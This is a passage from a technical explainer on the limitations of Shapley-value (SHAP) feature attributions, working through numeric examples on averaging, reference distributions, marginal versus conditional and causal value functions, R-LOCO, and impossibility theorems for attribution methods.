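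Very different models can also produce equal shares. Two independent inputs each get 50% whether the model multiplies or adds them. The inputs also get 50% each if the model uses only $x_1$ but $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it. According to Monteiro and colleagues, Shapley effects are limited because they can't separate interaction from dependence between inputs, and because they can credit an input that has no effect on the output.

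### Dropping features with small averages

A feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value may not be safe to drop, even if the value is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which the data points lie on a ring in two dimensions. The output depends on both features, but the attribution of one feature is zero at every point on the ring.

A smaller example works the same way. Feature $x_1$ can be $a$, $b$ or $c$, and $x_2$ can be 0 or 1. Only the three combinations in bold occur in the data, and they occur equally often. The entries are the model's outputs.

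| | $x_1=a$ | $x_1=b$ | $x_1=c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | **1** | **−1** | 0 |
| $x_2=1$ | −5 | 5 | **0** |

Suppose SHAP fills in absent features from random rows of the data. The average output is 0. For the input $(a,0)$, the payoff of $x_1$ alone is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-5)=-1$, because $x_2$ is 0 in two thirds of the rows. The payoff of $x_2$ alone is 0, and the payoff of both features together is 1. So $x_1$ lowers the expected output by 1 if it joins first and raises it by 1 if it joins second. Its attribution is the average of these two changes, which is 0, and the attribution of $x_2$ is +1.

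For $(b,0)$, $x_1$ again gets 0 and $x_2$ gets −1. For $(c,1)$, both get 0. The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore zero. Yet $(a,0)$ and $(b,0)$ have the same value of $x_2$ and different outputs, so the difference must come from $x_1$.

The problem comes from the outputs of −5 and 5, which belong to combinations that never occur in the data. SHAP creates those combinations when it fills in one feature without regard to the other. To construct their counterexample, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming, an optimisation method, to choose outputs off the ring that cancel the attributions on it. Their result shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

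Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, so that any value of one feature can appear with any value of another, and then average the attributions on the shuffled data. In the small example, this adds $(a,1)$, where $x_1$ gets −3, and $(b,1)$, where it gets +3. The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2/3.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's attribution is zero at every combination of this kind exactly when the output doesn't depend on the feature at any of them. They write the attribution as $Af-Bf$, where $A$ averages the payoffs of coalitions that include the feature and $B$ averages the payoffs of those that leave it out. $Bf$ can't depend on the feature, so if the attribution is zero everywhere, $Af$ equals $Bf$ and can't depend on it either. Because $A$ is reversible and turns functions that don't depend on the feature into functions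 that also don't, $f$ can't depend on the feature. The proof requires the attribution to be zero at every point where SHAP runs the model, so checking only real data is not enough.

In practice, attributions are rarely exactly zero. If a model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than $d^2\epsilon$. A similar guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra error term. The bound is loose, because a function that always outputs 1/2 has a mean squared difference from the model of at most 1/4. With 10 features, the bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025.

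The guarantee also allows large errors for a few people. If dropping a feature changed the output from 0 to 1 for one person in 10,000, the mean squared difference would be only 0.0001.

A large value on shuffled data doesn't prove that a feature matters in real cases, because the output may depend on it only for combinations that never occur. It also doesn't show that a new model would need the feature. If a model averages two identical inputs, both have equal attributions, but a retrained model could use just one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats choosing features as a separate problem, because the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good selection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their own method as a correction for people who already drop features based on SHAP averages, not as a first choice for selecting features.

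### Plots, clusters and subgroups

Plotting every local attribution avoids the third average. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values with a "beeswarm" plot for a model of mortality risk. In the beeswarm plot, each person has a dot in every feature's row. The dot's horizontal position shows how far the feature raised or lowered that person's predicted risk, and its colour shows the feature's value. Many medical tests had long tails to the right, so a feature with a small average sometimes raised a person's predicted risk a great deal.

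A dependence plot shows a feature's value on one axis and its attribution on the other. In the same model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 received different attributions for different people, partly because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more at younger ages. Averaging the attributions of everyone with that reading would hide these differences.

Plots can also reveal temporary problems. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a simulated hospital system that predicted how long procedures would take. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they plotted the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms over time, they could see when the swap began.

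A beeswarm plot shows each feature in its own row, however, so it doesn't show which dots belong to the same person. For the product model, the row for $x_1$ has one pile of dots at +0.5 and another at −0.5. Positive and negative values of $x_1$ are equally common in both piles, so the row doesn't show that the sign of the attribution depends on whether $x_1$ matches $x_2$.

Clustering groups cases that have similar sets of attributions. In a simulation in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), this split one class into two subgroups, one with positive values of a first feature and negative values of a second, and the other with the signs reversed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found clusters that received similar predictions for different reasons. Averaging over all cases would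 have combined those reasons into a pattern that might fit none of the clusters.

Both papers then average the attributions within each cluster, which again hides differences between its members. Cases with similar attributions may not even have similar inputs. In the product model, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) belong to the same cluster because both inputs get +0.5 in each case, although their values have opposite signs in the two cases.

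Analysts can instead define subgroups by the inputs, such as patients over 60, and report each group's average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) looks for useful groups by measuring how widely a feature's local effects vary around their mean. A wide spread suggests that the feature interacts with others and that splitting the data may help. The R-LOCO method in *Regional Explanations* (2026) also works at a level between single predictions and the whole data set.

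For the product model, splitting the cases by $x_2$ makes the effect of $x_1$ consistent within each group. A higher $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is +1 and lowers it when $x_2$ is −1. But the signed mean for $x_1$ is still 0 in both groups, because $x_1$ is positive in half the cases in each group and negative in the other half. Splitting by $x_1$ as well gives averages of +0.5 and −0.5, but every case in a group then has the same inputs, so the average is just the local attribution.

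The choice of reference distribution also affects subgroup averages. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that SHAP usually fills in absent features from the whole data set, which can make an analysis misleading for patients who respond differently from the general population. An analyst can use their subgroup as the reference instead, but the signed means over that subgroup will then all be zero, because the averaged cases and the reference distribution are again the same.

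## What is averaged inside the explanation of one prediction

A Shapley explanation of a single prediction does not average over cases, but it still averages over coalitions and reference inputs. Together, these averages can assign credit to an input that the model did not use.

### Credit for an unused input

Suppose a model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a switch, $s$. It outputs $x_1$ if the switch is 0 and $x_2$ if the switch is 1. The inputs vary independently, both numbers have a mean of 0, and the switch is 1 half the time. For the input $x_1=2$, $x_2=4$, $s=0$, the model outputs 2 and doesn't use $x_2$.

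A coalition's payoff is the output to expect from knowing only its members. Someone who knows only that $x_2$ is 4, for example, should expect 4 half the time and 0 on average the rest of the time, so the payoff is 2. The eight payoffs are:

| Known inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 |
| $s$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3 |
| $x_1$ and $s$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ and $s$ | 0 |
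| All three | 2 |

$x_2$ raises the expected output by 2 if it joins before the switch and adds nothing if it joins after, because the switch has already excluded it. It comes before the switch in half of the joining orders, so its Shapley value is 1. $x_1$ adds 1 before the switch and 2 after it, so its value is 1.5. The switch adds 0 if it joins first, 1 after $x_1$ alone, −2 after $x_2$ alone and −1 after both, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.5, and the three values add up to the output of 2.

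The credit for $x_2$ grows with its size. If $x_2$ were 12, its Shapley value would be 3, twice that of $x_1$, and the model would still output 2.

The average over reference inputs also hides the difference between two cases. If the reference input has its switch at 0, so does every mixture of it with the real input, and $x_2$ never matters. If the reference input has its switch at 1, $x_2$ matters in some mixtures.

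| Reference inputs | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with $s=0$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Those with $s=1$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

So the value of 1 for $x_2$ is an average of 0 and 2, whichever way we split it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe this kind of attribution as the expected result of comparing the input with one randomly drawn reference input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes a proof that the two calculations agree and a warning against comparing the input with the average reference input instead. That shortcut works for linear models but fails in this example, because the average input has its switch at 1/2, a setting the model doesn't have.

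### Four ways to treat an absent feature

These inputs are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. When inputs are correlated, an analyst has to decide whether knowing one should change what is assumed about the others. Below, $x$ is the real input, $r$ is a single reference input, $X$ is an input drawn at random, and $\bar C$ is the set of features outside coalition $C$.

| Value function | Payoff of coalition $C$ | Question it answers |
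|---|---|---|
| Single-baseline | $f(x_C,r_{\bar C})$ | Why this output and not the output for $r$? |
| Marginal | $E[f(x_C,X_{\bar C})]$ | How does feeding these values to the model move its average output? |
| Conditional | $E[f(X)\mid X_C=x_C]$ | How does learning these values change the output one should expect? |
| Causal | $E[f(X)\mid do(X_C=x_C)]$ | How would setting these values in the world change the expected output? |

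The marginal version fills in absent features from random rows of the data, while the conditional version uses only rows that share the known values. The $do$ in the causal version is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but moving the needle to that reading doesn't cause rain.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why this matters using a model that ignores its second input, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1.

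Under the conditional value function, the expected output starts at 1/2. Learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises it to 1, because $x_1$ must then also be 1. So $x_2$ adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, and its Shapley value is the average, 1/4. In general, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $x_1/2-1/4$, which is never zero. Under the marginal value function, setting the second input to 1 doesn't change the output, so $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1/2.

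The causal version depends on why the inputs match. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal 1. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if something else causes both, then setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$.

| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-baseline, $r=(0,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
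| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or they share a cause | 1/2 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version because a program's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can change one input without changing the others, even when the features are strongly correlated in the world. On this view, it is wrong to give credit to an input the program never reads.

Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values based on the training data gave credit to the other seven as well. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, learning any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so all ten end up with equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to produce this result.

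Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that the marginal version leaves out indirect causes. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10 and 6,241 for December 3. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, even though 13°C was cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, so they explained the two days differently.

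The causal version can also split each feature's Shapley value into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other features, but it requires knowledge that the data alone can't supply. Heskes and colleagues had to assume that season affects weather, which is easy to accept. The causal direction is less obvious in their other example, obesity and sleep apnea, because each may worsen the other. They consider a complete causal model unrealistic in practice and designed their method to work with a partial ordering of causes.

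Most of this disagreement is about what needs explaining. The marginal version suits a developer looking for a bug, who wants to know what the program does with its inputs. A manager asking why December 3 looked so busy also wants to know about the world outside the program.

Two analysts can report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and mean different quantities, because the name is used for both the conditional and marginal versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast implementation for models made of decision trees, use the marginal version by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

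### Problems with both main choices

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22.

The conditional version needs an estimate of how the absent features vary for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features. Its results also depend on which columns the analyst counts as players. In the OR model from earlier, with inputs $A$ and $B$ both equal to 1, each input gets 1/8. If we add a third column, $C$, that always repeats $B$, knowing any one of the three still determines the output, so each gets 1/12. $A$'s share falls from half of the total to a third, although the model gives the same output for every case that can occur.

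Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect fairness audits. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a seemingly harmless column that matches it perfectly, two audits of the same function can give $B$ different attributions depending on whether they include $C$.

The marginal version avoids this if the model doesn't use $C$, but it runs the model on inputs that can't exist. Suppose a data set has a column $x_3$ calculated as $x_1x_2$. Filling in $x_3$ from another row breaks that relationship, and the model wasn't trained on such inputs. The −5 and 5 in the earlier table of outputs had their effect in the same way. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates.

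But neither estimation error nor correlation can explain the credit for $x_2$ in the switch example. The calculation is exact, and the inputs are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree.

### Models with several regions

Amoukou and Brunel, in *Regional Explanations*, prove that the switch example is one case of a general pattern. Their theorem covers models that divide the input space into boxes and use a different linear formula in each, with independent features. For a feature $l$ that doesn't help to set the boundaries between boxes, their result simplifies to

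$$\phi_l=(x_l-E[X_l])\sum_k a_{l,k}\,q_{l,k}$$

Here $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient in box $k$. The weight $q_{l,k}$ is the chance that a mixture of the real input and a reference input lands in box $k$, averaged over the coalitions the feature could join. The Shapley value therefore uses a weighted average of the coefficients in every box the mixtures reach, rather than the coefficient that applied to this case.

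In the switch example, half the joining orders have $x_2$ join while the switch is still unknown, and half the reference inputs then set the switch to 1. The switch is therefore 1 in a quarter of the mixtures, so the average coefficient of $x_2$ is 1/4 and its Shapley value is $4\times1/4=1$.

Amoukou and Brunel call such features irrelevant, but this is true only within the box that contains the case. A feature still gets an attribution of zero if its coefficient is zero everywhere and it sets no boundaries. Amoukou and Brunel argue that the same problem affects neural networks with piecewise linear units, which also apply different linear formulas in different regions, although the boundaries between those regions can be slanted.

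The opposite error is to give a value of zero to a feature that matters. This can happen when positive and negative contributions cancel, as in the earlier table of outputs, even if every combination of inputs occurs in the data. Suppose two independent inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 3 if both are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0 if they differ, so its average output is 1. When both inputs are 1, learning either one lowers the expected output to 1/2, and then learning the other raises it back to 1. Each input therefore gets $\tfrac12(-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12(\tfrac12)=0$, even though changing either input alone would lower the output from 1 to 0.

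These numbers have a good defence. Heskes and colleagues interpret a Shapley value as the difference in prediction between knowing and not knowing a feature. Someone who learns that $x_2$ is 4 before seeing the switch should raise their expected output from 0 to 2. The value 1 is correct as a measure of how much knowing this feature moves the expected output away from the reference average, averaged over all orders of learning the features.

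The defence doesn't help a developer who wants to know which inputs the model used. The model always received the switch's value, but half of the comparisons averaged into the attribution of 1 describe an observer who doesn't know it.

### R-LOCO and its results

Amoukou and Brunel propose a method for that developer. It builds on LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. Their regional version, R-LOCO, works as follows:

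1. Train one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it.
2. For each case, record how much worse the prediction is without each feature.
3. Group cases that have similar lists of these differences.
4. Assign a new case to the group whose members are closest to it, and report the group's average difference for each feature.

In the switch example, leaving out $x_2$ makes no difference to any case with $s=0$, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of exactly zero in a group made up only of such cases.

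Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models in which a switch determines which features matter. The first adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ if $x_6$ is negative, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ if it is positive. They left the switches out of the scoring and, for each case, checked what share of the features that mattered ranked at the top.

| Model | R-LOCO | R-LOCO with the true groups | Shapley values | LIME |
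|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear within each region | 97% | 100% | 41% | 53% |
| Curved within each region | 86% | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| With interactions | 67% | 94% | 44% | 44% |

The 41% for Shapley values is lower than the theorem implies. In the first model, as in the switch example, a used feature's exact Shapley value is three quarters of the feature's value, and an unused feature's is one quarter of its value. Ranking features by the absolute size of their Shapley values should therefore find the right ones about 80% of the time. R-LOCO's 97% would still be better, but by a much smaller margin.

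They also tested the methods on two real data sets by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring how much accuracy fell. On the diabetes data, accuracy fell most when the features were ranked by R-LOCO. On the California housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that. Grouping cases by their SHAP values did not improve on ordinary SHAP in the diabetes test.

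R-LOCO depends heavily on its groups. If a group contains cases from another region, the features used in that region get some credit, in proportion to the number of such cases. The method can also fail to separate regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if it is negative. Squared errors are the same on both sides, so the method can't separate the two regions unless it also records the direction of each change.

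Some of R-LOCO's success comes from leaving out one feature at a time, which keeps the switch visible. But leaving out one feature at a time also brings back the "1 OR 1" problem, where both inputs would get zero. R-LOCO also reports an average increase in error over a group, so everyone in the group gets the same numbers, and those numbers can't show whether a feature raised or lowered one person's prediction.

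### Why interactions don't fit into one number per feature

A single number per feature works well for an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a feature's marginal Shapley value is then its own term in the sum minus that term's average, whatever values the other features take. Conversely, if every Shapley value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive.

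When features interact, a feature's attribution depends on the rest of the input. In the switch example, $x_1$ gets three quarters of its value when the switch is 0 and one quarter when it is 1. The product model is a more extreme case. Kumar and colleagues show that if its $d$ inputs are independent and have a mean of 0, each input gets $1/d$ of the output, regardless of that input's size. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

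Kumar and colleagues trace this to the axioms, especially linearity. Linearity is natural for additive models, but they see less reason to want it for other models.

Interaction indices are a partial remedy. They give numbers to pairs or larger groups of features as well as to single ones. The Shapley interaction index for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(C)$$

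$$\Delta_{ij}(C)=v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)$$

The second line measures how much the two features contribute jointly beyond the sum of their separate contributions. In the switch example, the index is +1 for $x_1$ and $s$, −2 for $x_2$ and $s$, and 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each feature's Shapley value includes half of each interaction involving that feature. Subtracting these halves leaves separate effects of 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and 0 for the switch.

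This is more informative than a value of 1 for $x_2$, because it shows that $x_2$ alone raises the expected output by 2 and that the switch cancels the whole increase. In the example with inputs 10 and 0.1, the separate effects are both 0, and the interaction between the two inputs accounts for the whole output of 1.

Reporting an index for each pair of features makes the explanation longer and more complex. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and some models also have interactions among three or more features. In those models, a pair's index is an average over coalitions in which opposite effects may cancel. The index also still depends on the reference distribution.

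An analyst can check whether interactions are small enough to ignore. Among cases similar to the one being explained, Günther and colleagues measure how much each feature's Shapley value varies between cases with the same value of that feature. If the average variance is at most $\epsilon$ for each of $d$ features, some additive model matches the real one in that neighbourhood with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\epsilon$. When this bound is small, one number per feature is a fair summary of how the model treats similar cases.

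### One contestant, two valid explanations

Even with the model, the person and the value function fixed, changing what the prediction is compared with can change which feature ranks first. The usual comparison is with the average output, but Kumar and colleagues point out that no case may actually have that output. In the parliament example, the average result is half a bill passed, which no vote can produce.

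Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, gives an example in which a more specific comparison is useful. A neural network decides who gets to audition for a survival show, using each applicant's muscle mass, height and gender. It learned from data that follow these rules:

- Applicants with muscle mass up to 50 get a "no", and those above 100 get a "yes".
- Men between 50 and 100 get a "maybe".
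- Women between 50 and 100 get a "maybe" if their height score is above 50, and a "no" otherwise.

One applicant is a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height score of 47. She gets a "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe".

An ordinary SHAP analysis compares her with everyone in the training data. Pliatsika found that muscle mass ranked first in this explanation and gender also scored highly. The second analysis compares her only with people who got a "maybe", and explains whether the model outputs "maybe" instead of explaining its output in general. In this analysis, muscle mass contributes nothing and gender is the main reason.

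Applying the Shapley formula to the rules themselves gives the same rankings. The first column below codes "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2, and the second shows changes in the probability of a "maybe".

| Feature | Compared with everyone | Compared with people who got a "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle mass, 91 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Gender, woman | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Height, 47 | −0.21 | −0.43 |

Both columns are correct. When she is compared with everyone, her muscle mass counts against her because some applicants have more than 100 and get a "yes". Those applicants are irrelevant to her agent's question, because everyone who got a "maybe" has a muscle mass in the same range as hers. The difference matters when judging whether the decision was discriminatory, since gender comes second in one explanation and first in the other.

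Changing only the reference group shifts the total of the attributions by the difference between the average outputs for the old and new groups. For a student with a B+, the attributions add up to a positive number if the reference group is students who failed, and a negative number if it is students who got an A+.

Pliatsika considers the objection that researchers should settle on one standard version of the game to make explanations easier to compare. She replies that explanations based on a standard game may not address the question people have. She also doubts that better causal knowledge would remove the need to choose. A complete causal model could show how height depends on gender, but not whether this applicant should be compared with everyone who applied or with the people who got a "maybe".

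## Inferring what would have changed the decision

The contestant's agent may also want to know what she could change to get a "maybe". Changing the feature with the most negative attribution may not help, even when the model has only one input. In that case there are no coalitions to average over, and the Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output, which doesn't show how a different input would change the output.

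If $f(x)=\sin x$ and $x$ is uniform over a full period, the average output and the output at $x=0$ are both 0, so the attribution at $x=0$ is 0. But the slope there is 1, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output by almost the same amount.

The model $f(x)=1-x^2$, with $x$ uniform between −2 and 2, has an average output of −1/3, because the average of $x^2$ is 4/3. At $x=0.5$ the output is 0.75, so the attribution is about +1.08, but raising $x$ from there lowers the output.

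These attributions do measure the average effect of replacing a feature's value with a random one from the reference distribution. Replacing the 0.5 this way would lower the output by 1.08 on average. Marginal Shapley values have the same meaning in any additive model. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would happen if she earned 10% more, not if her income were replaced with a random one.

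### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same problem affects every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here applies only to additive models, and means that each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Together, the two properties require each feature's attribution in an additive model to equal the feature's own term minus that term's average.

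Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the real one.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near $x$, such as whether its output rises or falls as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right over all models with the second. A coin toss scores 1/2 on both. Always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. The theorem is that no rule can beat this trade-off:

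$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

This result requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value and the reference distribution to include some values outside the range the user is asking about. One training example beyond that range is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks built from piecewise linear units usually are.

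A small example shows how the proof works. Let the reference distribution be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the user asks about changes of up to 0.5 around $x=0$. Within that range, one model outputs $x$ and another outputs $-x$. Below −0.5 each model stays flat, and above 0.5 each continues as a straight line with slope $\beta$. Both models have an average output of $\beta/16$ and output 0 at $x=0$, so both have an attribution of $-\beta/16$. If $\beta$ is −16, the attribution is +1 for both models, even though one rises around 0 and the other falls. The attribution depends only on what the models do above 0.5, which the user didn't ask about.

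The general proof adjusts the slope outside the range in the same way to pair any local behaviour with any attribution. Narrowing the range doesn't help, because the reference distribution still extends beyond it. Unlike the attribution, the model's slope at $x$ shows how the output responds to a small enough change.

Researchers can misread Shapley values near zero as well as large ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result for patient survival. The sine model shows why a value near zero doesn't imply that there is no effect.

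The theorem is about guarantees, however. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over every model in the class, so a rule can fail because of a single pair of models. That rule could still be right about most of the models that people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at an average case. They compared the attribution at $x=1$ with the slope there for models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference average of $x$ is 0 and that of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, if $n$ is 2 and the average of $x^2$ is 0.75, the slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The signs therefore disagree for the roughly 31% of models with $a$ between 0.5 and 4.

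### Tests on eight datasets

They then tested neural networks trained on three image datasets and five tabular datasets, which covered subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test examples. The networks were right on 80% to 100% of test cases in the seven classification tasks.

To find the correct answers, the researchers moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

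SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test, across 40 cut-offs. Bilodeau and colleagues report curves of sensitivity against false alarms rather than one score per method. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks: the slope itself, an average of slopes over nearby inputs, and LIME. On images, where each feature was one pixel, no method did much better than guessing.

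The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage, though, because it compared each attribution with a cut-off and ignored the feature's value. SHAP would often fail such a test even on a linear model, where each attribution is a coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

Suppose each extra 1,000 of debt lowers a credit score by 2 points, the average applicant owes 10,000, and this applicant owes 6,000. The attribution for debt is +8, even though more debt would lower the score. The positive sign means only that this applicant's debt lowers the score less than the average debt would.

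Someone who knows the applicant's debt and the average debt can divide the attribution of +8 by the difference of −4 and recover the coefficient of −2 exactly. The same division works for any linear model, unless the feature is exactly at its average. This is the main case in which attributions show what a change would do. The same relationship may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better in the experiments when the reference input had every feature at its minimum rather than its mean. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model a positive attribution then always means a positive coefficient.

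The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because its rules may use the feature's value and the reference distribution. Knowing both is enough for a linear model but not for a flexible one.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what the question is and then querying the model. If an applicant asks whether earning 10% more would change the decision, one run with the higher income gives the answer, but broader questions take more runs.

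Suppose a user wants to know whether any increase in a feature up to $\delta$ would change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. The user tries $n$ random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the output changes for any of them. This procedure never gives a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues put its chance of detecting a real effect at

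$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. The formula counts values on both sides of the point where the output changes most. If that point is at one end of the range, there are values on only one side, and it takes 11 runs to pass 90%.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of this size more than 90% of the time. SHAP also needs many runs. In their tabular experiments, they combined 100 reference inputs with 500 sampled coalitions, so each explanation used 50,000 mixed inputs.

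Querying has other limits. It requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has. It also shows what the model would output if only the chosen inputs changed, but in reality a higher income might also change the applicant's savings.

### Features that guarantee the result

A different criticism comes from researchers who use logic to analyse classifiers. They define an abductive explanation as a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. If those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take, and no feature can leave the set without breaking the guarantee. In symbols, for a classifier $h$ and input $x$, a set $A$ guarantees the prediction if

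$$x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in A\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x')=h(x)$$

for every possible input $x'$. A contrastive explanation is the reverse: a smallest set of features that can change the prediction if their values are free to change. In "1 OR 1", each input alone guarantees the result, so there are two abductive explanations with one feature each. The only contrastive explanation contains both inputs, since both must change to make the expression false.

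Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently, at least one contrastive explanation. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than every relevant one.

Their example has four binary inputs, and all 16 input combinations are equally likely. The model outputs 1 only if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 0, so the output is 0.

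| Feature | Shapley value | Belongs to an abductive explanation? | Output if it alone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +0.172 | No | 0 |
| $x_2$ | −0.120 | Yes | 1 |
| $x_3$ | −0.120 | Yes | 1 |
| $x_4$ | −0.120 | Yes | 1 |

The only abductive explanation is $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ together, because the output is 0 whenever all three are 0. $x_1$ gets the largest attribution because the output can be 1 only when $x_1$ is 0. Learning first that $x_1$ is 0 therefore raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. As with the unused number in the switch example, the attribution correctly measures how informative the feature is on average. But if a person changed $x_1$ because it had the largest attribution, the output would stay at 0.

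Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 input combinations, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one. Across all functions and input combinations, the corresponding rates were about 10% and 0.2%. These functions may not resemble the models that people train.

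Relevance also has drawbacks as a measure of importance. It is all or nothing, and it treats every possible input alike, so a feature can count as relevant solely because of a combination that never occurs. $x_1$ does somewhat affect what could change the decision, because if it were 1, changing one of the other inputs would no longer have any effect.

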